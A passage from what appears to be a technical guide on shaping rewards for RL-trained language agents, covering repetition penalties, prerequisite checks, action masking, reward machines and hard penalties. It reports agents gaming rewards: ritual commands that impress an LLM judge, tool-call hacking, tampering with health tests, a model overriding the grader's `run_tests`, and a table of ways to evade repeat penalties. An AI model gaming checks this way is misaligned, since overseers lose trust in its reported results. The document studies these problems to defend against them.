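A step counts as repetitive here if either the action or the observation has occurred before. The table can't isolate the penalty's effect, because the two agents also differ in their training algorithm and the success rates for GiGPO come from its original publication. The size of the ALFWorld difference is also uncertain. In a separate test on 128 episodes, a GiGPO agent trained by Dupty and colleagues repeated observations in 16.7% of its steps, compared with 8.7% for the penalised agent. Episodes in that test were much shorter, averaging 14.7 and 12.5 steps.

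A controlled experiment in ALFWorld gives better evidence. Dupty and colleagues trained two PPO agents with the same settings and the same random seed, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, they tested both in household scenes from training and in new ones:

| Measure | Familiar scenes, no penalty | Familiar scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
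|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible actions per episode, after the first | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |

An agent that succeeds sooner has less time to repeat itself, so these figures alone don't show whether less repetition led to more success or the reverse. The training record helps to answer this, because the penalized agent explored more widely before the clear gain in success. Around training step 50, both agents succeeded in about 21% of their training episodes, and both averaged 44.8 steps per episode, but the penalized agent saw 21.6 different observations per episode, compared with 14.7 for the other. Each setting had only one run, however, so chance may account for some of the difference.

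The WebShop result is harder to interpret. The success rate was 13 percentage points higher than GiGPO's, but repetition fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%, so less repetition probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The controlled experiment also didn't include WebShop.

The small effect on repetition has two likely causes. Shopping often requires returning to an earlier page of search results, so some repeats are useful. WebShop episodes also contained only about two repetitive steps each, so the penalty would be at most 0.05 of the success reward. By comparison, early in ALFWorld training, the penalized agent repeated about 30 observations per episode, for a penalty of about 0.75.

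The setup also had the mismatch described earlier, because the prompt showed only the most recent observations while the penalty covered the whole episode. An agent in ALFWorld could therefore be penalised for returning to a cupboard whose contents no longer appeared in its prompt.

### Why stopping early also reduces the penalty

Dupty and colleagues prove that their penalty measures how much of the environment an agent has seen. Suppose an episode contains L observations, of which K are different. The other L − K are repeats, so the total deduction is

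c × (L − K)

For a fixed length L, the agent minimizes this deduction by making K as large as possible, which means seeing as many different things as it can. The result depends on L being fixed, a condition that Dupty and colleagues state explicitly.

If the agent can choose when to stop, it can also reduce the deduction by stopping early, which makes L smaller. With c = 1/40, an agent that makes 41 observations, 25 of them distinct, loses 16/40 = 0.4. An agent that stops after five distinct observations loses nothing, although it has explored far less.

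This caused no visible trouble in ALFWorld because failed episodes ran to the step limit, so an agent could shorten an episode only by succeeding. In the repair example, the agent can close the incident at any time, and closing it immediately avoids every repeat penalty, which is one way into the inaction trap. A designer who cites the coverage result should therefore check whether the agent controls episode length.

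### Penalties for ritual actions in a terminal

Some repetition serves only to satisfy a check. *Lean4AgenticRL* trains agents to fix software and work through a terminal. Besides the outcome reward, it gives a reward for each stage of the work whose goals the agent has met, and a language model judges some of those goals. Agents learned to impress the judge with *ritual actions*, which are actions performed only because a check looks for them. To prevent this, a program checks every step for six patterns:

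- the third run in a row of the same command
- commands that do nothing or only wait, such as `true`, `exit` or `sleep`
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed values
- a step without any command or tool call, unless it is the last one
- the same command again within a stage, when no tool call has changed the environment since the previous run

The list combines two of the definitions of a repeat with several rules against empty actions. It could penalise reasonable actions in tasks that require waiting. An agent that runs `sleep` while a program compiles breaks the second rule, and one that keeps checking the progress breaks the last rule.

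The program sets the reward of a flagged step to −1, unless it was already lower. The outcome reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The stage reward adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one, which gives the following rewards:

| Result of the rollout | Result of the stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Goals met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success | Goals not met | 0.5 | −1 |
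| Failure | Goals met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure | Goals not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The rule therefore deducts up to 2.5 in a successful rollout and at most 0.2 in a failed one, so it mainly targets useless steps in successful rollouts.

It also applies only to some groups of rollouts. If some, but fewer than 75%, of the rollouts in a group succeed, every step receives only the outcome reward. A ritual action in a successful rollout then earns 1, the same as every other step in that rollout.

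Even where the rule applies, a reward of −1 doesn't always discourage the action, because training compares each step's reward with the rewards of other steps in the same stage across the group. Suppose every rollout failed and most also missed the goals of one stage. The average reward for that stage is then close to −1.2. A flagged step in one of the few rollouts that met the goals gets −1, which is above average, so training makes the ritual action more likely.

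Penalising a single step still has an advantage over penalising the whole rollout, since the useful steps keep their reward. Similarly, in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model had learned to lengthen its reasoning on hard problems by repeating itself, and a penalty worked best when applied to the repeated words, presumably because this identified where the repetition had occurred.

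*Lean4AgenticRL* tested its step checks by training a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters for 30 steps, with and without them. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model solved 56.0% of the issues with the checks and 49.4% without them. Without the checks, the model also issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than with the checks. It filled its record with `echo` commands, repeated read-only commands and placeholders, which almost disappeared when the checks were used.

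The experiment removed all six checks at once, so it can't separate the effect of the repeat rules from that of the rules against empty commands. The near-disappearance of ritual actions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the program counts only the patterns it was written to detect, and an agent that had learned to vary its commands would also score close to zero. The higher solve rate is more convincing because it doesn't depend on those patterns. Ritual actions earned reward only because a language model was judging the stages, so a project that rewards only the outcome may have less need for these checks.

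### Penalizing only repeats that are also wrong

A designer can protect useful repeats by adding a second condition. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that act on what they see in images, and rewarded them for describing the current situation correctly and predicting what would come next. A language model judged the answers, and some agents learned to write generic sentences that the judge accepted but that didn't reflect the actual situation.

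Wang and colleagues first replaced the judge's overall impression with a more exact score. A language model turns the agent's description into a structured list of facts, and a program compares the list with the true state. The resulting F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the agent states something false and when it leaves something out. The program also keeps track of the sentences that the agent has produced most often. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, it deducted 0.1 only if both conditions held:

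1. The sentence was among the agent's most frequent ones.
2. Its F1 score was below 0.7.

The second condition matters because the same description can be true more than once. A box may be to the right of the player in hundreds of positions, and an agent that reports this correctly each time has done nothing wrong. But the penalty applies to sentences in the agent's reasoning, not to its moves, so an agent could push a box back and forth without a deduction as long as it described each position accurately.

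*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar condition for a mathematics problem. Its reward gives partial credit for intermediate steps, and the paper notes that models often repeat early steps to collect more of this credit. A language model flags circular reasoning, and a flagged response loses 0.3 only if it also fails to reach the exact answer. The total reward can't go below 0, so a flagged response with a partial credit of 0.2 loses only 0.2, and one with no credit loses nothing.

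Both rules need a reliable way to tell that something is wrong. A simulator tracks the position of every box, and a mathematics problem has a known answer. In the repair example, the designer knows the cause of the fault because the environment created it, so a program could penalise a repeated diagnosis only when it is wrong. A repeated log query has no correct answer to check against, so the best available substitute is to check whether it returned anything new.

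### How agents can evade each definition

There is direct evidence that agents produce harmless variations when these earn reward. The ritual actions in *Lean4AgenticRL* included placeholder commands as well as exact repeats. The agent in *sre-gym* likewise varied its hypotheses. Neither case shows an agent learning to get around a repeat penalty that was already in force. The evasions in the following table are inferences from the wording of each rule:

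| What the rule penalizes | Possible evasion | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Same command several times in a row | Alternate between two commands, or ask for 51 log lines rather than 50 | Count repeats over the whole episode and ignore minor settings |
| Same command with nothing changed | Write to an unused file before each run | Count only changes that could affect the result |
| Same observation | Add the current time to the output | Remove times and random values before comparing |
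| Documents seen before | Search for something irrelevant | Count new documents only if they bear on the task |
| Same wrong answer | Change a detail, or guess every possible answer in turn | Compare meanings and limit the number of submissions |
| Frequent sentence that is also wrong | Reword the sentence | Compare the facts it states |

Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can escape their penalty only by reaching a different state, because it controls its actions but not the text the environment returns. This is reasonable in ALFWorld, where the simulator generates every reply from a template. The argument fails in a terminal, where the agent can get new text without reaching a different state by repeatedly running a command such as `date`.

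The agent may avoid the penalty without a trick, because a busy online service writes new log lines every second, each with its own timestamp. In the repair example, an agent that repeated one query until the step limit could receive a new observation every time and never be penalised. To detect the repetition, the program would have to strip the timestamps and compare the kinds of message that the query returned.

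Stricter checks for repetition also penalise more legitimate actions. A check that ignores small differences between commands may treat queries about two different servers as repeats, although comparing servers is a sensible way to find a fault. If the agent repeats actions to collect a bonus, giving the bonus only once per log source avoids this trade-off.

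## Penalising actions taken before their prerequisites are met

An agent that never repeats itself can still act too early. In the repair example, it might restart a component before reading any logs. The penalty for repeated observations discouraged some premature actions in ALFWorld, because the simulator returns the same message for every impossible action. But restarting without a diagnosis is possible and sometimes works, so it produces no error message. To penalise such a restart, the designer has to specify each action's prerequisites.

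### Violations that the final result hides

An outcome reward rarely detects a missing prerequisite. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned the full reward on τ²-bench, a test where agents serve simulated customers. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success", meaning reaching the correct final state while violating a mandatory constraint. Many of the violations are mild, however. Across all the Claude conversations in *Willful Disobedience*, 449 of 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

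Asking a customer a question and calling a tool in the same message does harm when the call depends on the customer's reply. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on household tasks in ALFWorld, using distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts and learns to match a teacher model's preferences. After training, the student's success rate on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. In 55.8% of its conversations, it made a call that needed information or permission it had only just requested, compared with 0.5% before training. In one case it asked for a customer's user ID and, in the same message, looked up an example ID from the tool's documentation.

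ALFWorld returns a result immediately after every action, so the student never had to wait for a person there and probably carried over the habit of not waiting. The teacher made such calls in 0.38% of conversations, and a student trained on both kinds of task made none. A language model identified these violations, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement.

An agent can complete a task even when some of its calls fail outright. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' tool calls one by one to find the first that could not run. On a benchmark of multi-turn function calling, GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan and solved 94% of the tasks, but 53% of its rollouts contained an invalid call. Since only 6% of rollouts failed, at least about 89% of those with an invalid call must have succeeded. Training on the outcome alone would give such an agent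 little reason to check whether a call can run before making it.

### Writing prerequisites as predicates

A program can check a prerequisite if the designer writes it as a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from games. To go downstairs, the agent must be on a staircase, and to open a door, it must be next to a closed one. For tool calls, Rezaeian and colleagues require that the tool is available, the arguments fit its format, the stated preconditions hold, and any value the call refers to exists and has the right type.

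In the repair example, a designer might write the following rules:

| Action | What must be true beforehand | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record a diagnosis | The agent has received log lines from the component it names | Allow and deduct |
| Change a setting | The agent has recorded a diagnosis since the last failed repair | Allow and deduct |
| Restart a component | The agent has recorded a diagnosis, or the opening alert reports that the component has stopped | Allow and deduct |
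| Undo a release | The release exists and is the one now running | Refuse with an error message |

The program should check each predicate against the state before the action. Some restart commands print recent log lines, so a check made after the restart would count the agent as having seen the logs and miss the violation. When an agent sends several calls in one message, the program should check them all against the state before the message. If the agent queries the logs and restarts a component in the same message, it chose the restart without seeing the result of the query.

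A predicate can also cover where a value came from. A rule that a user ID must appear in an earlier customer message or tool result would have caught the call with the example ID, without a language model judging it. Other predicates need to expire after being met. A diagnosis that led to a failed repair is probably wrong, so the table lists a new one as a requirement.

One premature action can break several rules at once. If the deductions are added up, the penalty depends on how finely the designer divided the rules. Rezaeian and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their error counts by assigning each first failure a single cause, chosen in a fixed order. A designer can likewise limit the deduction to one per action.

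The list of rules can be short. For a series of file operations, Li and Shi replaced their hand-written rules with three general ones, based only on whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something, and on the environment's error codes. The agents learned almost as efficiently as with the hand-written rules. This works when the tools have clear descriptions, but general rules can't cover a requirement specific to one business, such as getting a manager's approval before a refund.

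### Refusing an action or deducting reward for it

When a prerequisite is missing, the environment can refuse the action, carry it out and deduct reward, or refuse it and deduct reward. Refusal suits actions that are impossible or would do lasting damage. It also removes the benefit of a lucky guess, since the agent can't fix the service by restarting a component early. But the agent may learn to rely on refusals by trying the restart first and then following the error message. This habit works only if the same actions are still refused after training. Deducting reward for each refused attempt gives the agent a reason to check prerequisites first.

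Blocking a premature action doesn't ensure that the agent performs the missing step. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical-privacy procedure in which an agent has to check for an agreement with a vendor before sending it patient data. A guard can block the transmission, but the agent may then stop without making the check. The paper's system instead turns a written procedure into a program that runs the required steps in order and calls the model only for decisions that need judgement. On 11 procedures, four models satisfied between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements when they read the text, and 100% when they ran inside the best compiled programs.

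The score is high partly because the program takes the steps whether or not the model would have chosen them. Enforcing the steps this way is a good solution for a deployed agent with a fixed procedure, but it is less useful for a designer who wants the policy itself to learn the order.

### Masking invalid actions

In games with a fixed list of actions, the usual way to refuse an invalid action is a *mask*, which prevents the policy from choosing it. If four actions each have a probability of 0.25 and one is invalid, the mask lowers that action's probability to almost 0 and raises the others to 0.33. Training then does not directly adjust the invalid action's score, because the mask has replaced that score with a constant.

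Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game where agents gather resources. An agent that gave an order to an empty square wasted its action. On the smallest map, a randomly chosen square held a usable unit 12.5% of the time, but on the largest only 0.3% of the time. The table shows the average reward near the end of training, over four runs per setting:

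| Map | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, the penalised agents usually learned to avoid invalid squares but gathered almost nothing. The mask worked on every map, although it covered only the choice of units and targets, so agents could still give other invalid orders.

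Zabounidis and colleagues explain part of the failure of unmasked training. Their example is a corridor that ends in a staircase. Going downstairs is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. The same network parameters determine the agent's behaviour at the staircase, so the action also becomes less likely at the one place where the agent needs it, before the agent has ever arrived. Under stated conditions, they prove that its probability at the staircase is at most

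e^(−K) ÷ n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the suppression from each training step. With ten actions and K = 3, the probability falls from 10% to at most 0.5%.

The proof assumes that all actions start out equally likely and that the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways. A language model starts out much more likely to take some actions than others and can read that it has reached a staircase, so the bound doesn't carry over directly, but the risk does. If an untrained agent in the repair example never records a diagnosis, every restart brings a penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid restarts altogether rather than to diagnose first.

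Masks have the opposite drawback, because an agent that never faces an invalid action has no reason to learn which actions are valid. The last column of the table shows how much worse it performs when the mask is removed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict validity as an extra task while the mask was in place. When they replaced the true mask with these predictions, the agent scored 43.2 rather than 43.9.

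A language model writes free text and can phrase a command such as a restart in many ways, so a designer can't easily mask it. Hiding a tool until its prerequisites are met is similar to masking, but creates the same dependence on the mask.

### Separating the penalty from the outcome reward

Li and Shi, whose outcome-trained agents broke the rules in nearly every episode, developed a method that keeps two signals apart during training. The outcome reward applies to the whole rollout, as usual. A rule engine, which is an ordinary program, also checks each action against the state before it and produces a second signal:

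1. If the action breaks a rule, the tokens that make up that action receive a penalty.
2. If the action does something that a rule requires, such as reading a file before changing it, its tokens receive a small *fulfilment credit*.
3. The trainer normalises the two signals separately and then combines them.

Suppose an agent restarts a component too early but still fixes the service, which gives the rollout an advantage of +1. If the normalised penalty is −1.5, the advantage for the restart's tokens falls to −0.5, while the other tokens keep +1. Training therefore discourages the early restart but still reinforces the useful work around it.

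Separate normalisation keeps the penalty's strength from depending on the outcomes in the group. If the trainer added both signals first and divided by their common standard deviation, the same violation would receive a smaller penalty in a group with mixed results than in one where every rollout succeeded. Attaching the signal to particular tokens also sped up learning. When Li and Shi added the same rule rewards into a single total for each rollout, the agent needed about twice as many episodes to learn a series of file operations.

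The full method adds a few scripted demonstrations of correct behaviour at the start of training and removes the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules. On system-administration and customer-service tasks not seen in training, nearly all episodes were free of violations, and success stayed high. The result held for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents took about as many actions as before, so the improvement did not come from doing less. Without the credits and demonstrations, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

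Li and Shi also tested the penalty on TerminalBench, where agents work through real shell commands. Here the rules flagged destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories, rather than only missing prerequisites. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters five times under each reward:

| Measure | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
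| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |

The penalty cut violations to less than a fifth, and the rise in productive actions shows that the agent had not merely become passive. But the model was too weak for the benchmark, and the difference in success is within the variation between runs. A more capable agent might have to give up some successful shortcuts to obey the rules, and this experiment can't measure how much that would reduce its success.

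### A prerequisite that the agent never tries

Rewards can strengthen only behaviour that occurs during training. Li and Shi showed this limit with a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and then request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the environment returned a success message but left the protected file unchanged.

The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. The fulfilment credit for reading the file had no effect because no rollout earned it, and drawing more samples from the same policy didn't help. A penalty on the premature write could have made writing less likely, but it would have given the agent no information about what to do instead. A single demonstration, which a program had generated from the rule, raised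 success on unseen tasks to 100%.

A designer can detect this problem before training by running the untrained model several dozen times and counting how often it performs each required step. If it never performs one of them, the policy needs a demonstration or a clearer environment. The false report of success made this task especially hard. An error message that identifies the missing access request might lead some rollouts to try it, and the credit could then reinforce the attempt.

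### Reducing credit for work that rests on an error

A missing or false prerequisite can also spoil later work. If an agent identifies the wrong component, even a careful repair of that component is useless, but the agent's message to affected customers may still be valid. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a method called DARS to reduce the credit only for work that depends on the unmet prerequisite.

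The method draws each task as a graph of predicates, with arrows from prerequisites to whatever depends on them. After an episode, a language model reads the record and marks which predicates each step verified, broke or repaired. A program then computes a potential, the measure of progress that earlier served for reward shaping:

Φ = (S₁w₁ + S₂w₂ + … + S_M w_M) ÷ M

M is the number of predicates. Sᵢ is 1 if predicate i is verified and 0 if it is broken or not yet established. The weight wᵢ is 1 if none of the predicate's prerequisites is broken. Otherwise it is

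wᵢ = e^(−λd)

where d is the number of arrows from the nearest broken prerequisite and λ sets how fast the discount fades in as d grows. With λ = 1, a predicate directly below a broken one keeps 37% of its credit, and one two arrows away keeps 14%. Each step earns the change in Φ, which most runs limited to between −0.3 and 0.3.

In WebShop, for instance, the product type is a prerequisite for the size and scent, while the price is independent. If an agent picks body wash when the customer wants lotion, it fails the product-type predicate, so the size and scent lose most of their credit while the price keeps all of it. Choosing the right product later restores the credit if the other choices are still valid.

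Chen and colleagues added DARS to GiGPO, the group-relative method mentioned earlier. In ALFWorld, after 500 training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 96.9% of unseen games with DARS and 86.9% without it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, which had less room to improve, the figures were 98.6% and 98.1%. These figures come from one training run per method, so chance could explain part of the gap. In WebShop, the larger model scored 1.5 points above a control given the same amount of extra training, and the smaller model showed no clear difference.

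Separate experiments changed the discount in ALFWorld with the smaller model. At 200 training steps, success was 92.0% with λ = 1 and 86.0% with no discount. A shorter series tried more values and reported the best score during training:

| Treatment of work below a broken prerequisite | Success |
|---|---|
| Full credit (λ = 0) | 90.2% |
| Mild discount (λ = 0.5) | 94.3% |
| Stronger discount (λ = 1) | 91.4% |
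| No credit | 84.2% |

Removing all credit did worst. One plausible reason is that much of the later work becomes useful again once the agent repairs the error.

The method reduces the weight of later work only when a prerequisite is broken. A prerequisite that the agent never attempted counts as unestablished, so an agent that repairs the service without any diagnosis still earns full credit for the repair and loses only the share for the diagnosis. To discourage the early repair, a designer needs to add a separate penalty or instruct the annotating model to mark the missing diagnosis as broken.

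The annotations are also less reliable than a program's checks. Six reviewers examined 54 annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and judged 63% correct, 22% slightly wrong and 15% seriously wrong.

Finally, the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end of an episode, so an agent keeps credit for partial progress. In a question-answering task, an agent trained with the graph credit but no reward for answering eventually made three searches on every question and never answered. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding a reward for giving an answer and a penalty for ending without one.

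### Testing the dependency formula by hand

A short calculation reveals another weakness. Suppose c₁ is a prerequisite for c₂, and c₂ is a prerequisite for both c₃ and c₄. In the repair example, c₁ could be identifying the failing component, c₂ diagnosing its fault, c₃ choosing a repair and c₄ writing a warning about the fault. With λ = 1, the four predicates contribute as follows:

| State | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Φ |
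|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| c₁ broken | 0 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| c₁ and c₂ broken | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.184 |

Breaking c₂ as well raises the potential from 0.160 to 0.184, so the agent earns 0.024 for making a second mistake. The formula uses only the distance to the nearest broken prerequisite. Once c₂ breaks, c₃ and c₄ are one arrow from an error rather than two, which increases their weight. Each gains 0.233, and their combined gain exceeds the 0.368 that c₂ loses. If the agent then corrects c₂ but leaves c₁ broken, it loses the 0.024.

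This follows from the formula, and no agent has learned to exploit it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a nearer break can raise a predicate's weight. Among 5,593 recorded steps that only broke predicates, they found one where the potential rose. Repairing c₁ also earns far more reward, since it returns the potential to 1. A simple fix is to use the *farthest* broken prerequisite instead. Breaking c₂ then lowers the potential from 0.160 to 0.068, and a new break can never raise it.

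The limit of 0.3 per step opens a second loophole. In a chain of three verified predicates, breaking the first lowers the potential by 0.83, but the agent loses only 0.3. If it then clears the error in one step and verifies the predicate again in the next, the potential rises by 0.50 and then 0.33, and the agent receives 0.3 each time. The cycle returns the task to its starting state with a net reward of 0.3. Chen and colleagues report this case and looked for it in 57,600 training episodes. Cycles of breaking and repairing occurred in 1.2% to 1.5% of episodes and did not become steadily more common. In a comparison on WebShop, the version without an effective limit also had a higher success rate, 67.7% against 63.0%, so there is little reason to keep the limit there.

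### When the agent performs the prerequisite but ignores the result

A precondition penalty can produce ritual actions, such as a log query that the agent makes only to satisfy the predicate and then ignores.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe the same behaviour in research agents and call it tool-call hacking: the agent calls search tools in the correct format, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what they return. Their training method checks for use in three ways:

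- **Citation.** Each search result has an identifier. Before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it relies on. Valid, consistent citations earn 1 and others lose 1.
- **Replacement.** The trainer replaces a cited result with irrelevant text and measures how far the agent's probability of calling the results helpful falls. A larger fall earns more. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
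- **Support.** A language model scores whether the cited results support the final answer. This score counts most early in training, and correctness gradually takes over.

The citation check alone would encourage another empty action, since an agent can cite any valid identifier. The replacement check is harder to pass without reading the text. But it measures how the agent judges the results, not what it decides afterwards, so an agent could learn to judge relevance accurately and still answer from memory. The support check partly addresses this problem.

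Ma and colleagues compared their agent with one they trained using the same search tools but ordinary rewards for format and correctness. On two sets of questions that require several facts, their agent scored 54.9 and 68.3 for word overlap with the reference answers, while the other scored 50.3 and 61.2. Removing the support score made training unstable, and it often collapsed. The comparison between the two agents covers the whole method, including initial training on GPT-5 examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking use.

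In the repair example, a version of the citation check that needs little compute requires the diagnosis to quote a log line that the agent has received and that mentions the component it blames. For a stronger test, the designer can stop an episode just after the log query, continue it twice with logs that point to different components, and compare the repairs. An agent that restarts the same component both times isn't using the logs. This test requires extra rollouts, so a designer might apply it to a small sample of episodes.

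### Prerequisites that are wrong for some cases

A rule that works for most episodes can be harmful in others. In an outage, an engineer may sensibly undo the latest release at once and look for the cause later, but a rule that always requires a diagnosis first would penalise this. A rule can also be too specific if it copies the order of one successful episode. An agent might then lose reward for reading the metrics before the logs, even though the order is irrelevant. Rezaeian and colleagues avoid this in evaluation by checking whether each call could run in the state the agent had reached, rather than whether the sequence matches a reference.

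Chen and colleagues measured how much false dependencies reduce performance. In WebShop, they replaced the graph of requirements with a single chain that followed the order of the episode, so an early mistake reduced the credit for everything after it, even unrelated steps. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 49.0%.

False rules can also make an agent avoid the action they govern. Li and Shi applied general rules, such as confirming before making a call, to an airline customer-service task where success depended on understanding the airline's policy. The agent soon stopped making the calls that could break a rule and no longer solved the task. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this collapse, but average reward was no higher than with training on the outcome alone. An agent that follows such rules can still make a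 permitted change that the customer does not want.

Many of these errors come from defining a prerequisite as an action the agent must take rather than information it must have. The condition "the agent has queried the logs" fails for an agent that learned the same thing from a metrics page or the opening alert. "The agent has received evidence that this component is failing" covers all three sources, though the designer has to list which sources count. Exceptions also belong in the predicate, as in the rule above that allows an immediate restart when the alert reports that a component has stopped. If the designer can't tell whether an unusual order of actions is valid, it is safer to record it without deducting reward, since the outcome reward will still favour it if it works.

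## Hard penalties for skipped phases and forbidden shortcuts

An agent skips a phase when it leaves out a step the task requires. For example, it might meet every prerequisite for a repair but close the incident without checking that the repair worked. A *forbidden shortcut* is an action the agent should never take, such as lowering the threshold in the health test so that a broken service passes. Either can earn the full outcome reward, and designers often give both a hard penalty, but they need different detectors because a skipped phase is missing from the record and a forbidden shortcut is present in it.

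### Detecting a skipped phase

The simplest way to detect skipped phases is for the environment to keep a record of completed ones. It marks a phase as complete when it detects the corresponding event, regardless of what the agent claims to have done. It also has to clear that mark if a later action makes the phase's result out of date. For example, an agent might test the service, change another setting and then close the incident. If the change doesn't clear the mark, the record will show a successful test even though the current configuration hasn't been tested.

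A *reward machine* handles such cases. It is a short list of states, with rules for which event moves the episode from one state to another and what reward the move earns. For the repair example, it might look like this:

| Phase reached | Event | Next phase | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Relevant log lines arrive | Inspected | 0 |
| Inspected | Agent records a diagnosis | Diagnosed | 0 |
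| Diagnosed | Agent applies a repair | Repaired | 0 |
| Repaired | Health test fails | Inspected | 0 |
| Repaired | Health test passes | Verified | 0 |
| Verified | Agent changes the service again | Repaired | 0 |
| Verified | Agent closes the incident | End | 1 |
| Any other phase | Agent closes the incident | End | Hard penalty |

Writing the rules out like this makes mistakes easier to find. Here, a service that recovers by itself needs no repair, but the agent can reach "Verified" only by making one, so it would have to make a pointless change before it could close. The designer can fix this by allowing a move from "Diagnosed" to "Verified" when the health test passes.

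The reward for closing now depends on the phase. In long episodes, the prompt may drop early steps, so the environment should print the current phase in each observation.

Li and Shi advise designers to penalise actions that a program can check and never a lack of progress, because penalising a lack of progress leads to the inaction trap. A missing phase is an absence, but the table applies the penalty to an action, which is closing the task without that phase. An agent that runs out of steps before verifying gets no reward, but it loses less than one that presents unchecked work as finished.

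### Detecting a forbidden shortcut

The best defence against tampering with tests is to ensure that it earns no reward. The environment can grade the work with a copy of the tests that the agent can't write to, or restore the original files before grading. To penalise the attempt as well, the environment can log every write to a protected file. Comparing the files only at the end would miss an agent that changed a test, used it and then changed it back.

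The list of protected files should be short. Fixing a bug often includes writing new tests, so a ban on touching any test file would penalise good work.

File protection also doesn't prevent shortcuts that leave the files unchanged. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment in which the model's program and the grading function ran in the same Python process. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests` would check the solution. If the model's program defined its own `run_tests`, that version replaced the real one.

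A rule against defining `run_tests` would catch this, but someone has to think of the rule first. For shortcuts that no rule covers, designers use a *monitor*, which can be a language model that reads the rollout and scores how suspicious it looks, or a probe, a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activations. Monitors make mistakes, which affects how hard the penalty should be.

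### Forms of hard penalty

To penalize a skipped phase or forbidden shortcut, a designer can deduct a large amount from the return, set the return to zero, replace it with a fixed low score, or compare rollouts by violations first and reward second. The table applies each method to five rollouts. The failed rollouts start at −0.4 because of smaller penalties, such as those for repeated actions.

| Rollout | Return before the hard penalty | Deduct 2 per violation | Set to zero | Fixed low score | Rank by violations, then reward |
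|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no violation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1st |
| Success, one violation | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3rd |
| Failure, no violation | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2nd |
| Failure, one violation | −0.4 | −2.4 | 0 | −1 | 4th |
| Failure, three violations | −0.4 | −6.4 | 0 | −1.2 | 5th |

**A large deduction** is the most common hard penalty. It applies to each violation, but it works only if the rest of the reward has a maximum. The outcome reward in the repair example is at most 1, so a deduction of 2 makes the total negative whenever the agent tampers. If the agent earned a share of the profit it made, a profitable enough shortcut would outweigh any fixed deduction.

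Making the deduction enormous doesn't solve this, and it damages group-relative training. Suppose four rollouts of the same task include two honest successes with a return of 1, an honest failure with a return of 0, and one that tampered with the health test. GRPO's normalised advantages depend on the tampering rollout's return as follows:

| Return of the tampering rollout | Advantage of an honest success | Advantage of the honest failure | Advantage of the tampering rollout |
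|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| −10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | −1.73 |
| −100 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −1.73 |

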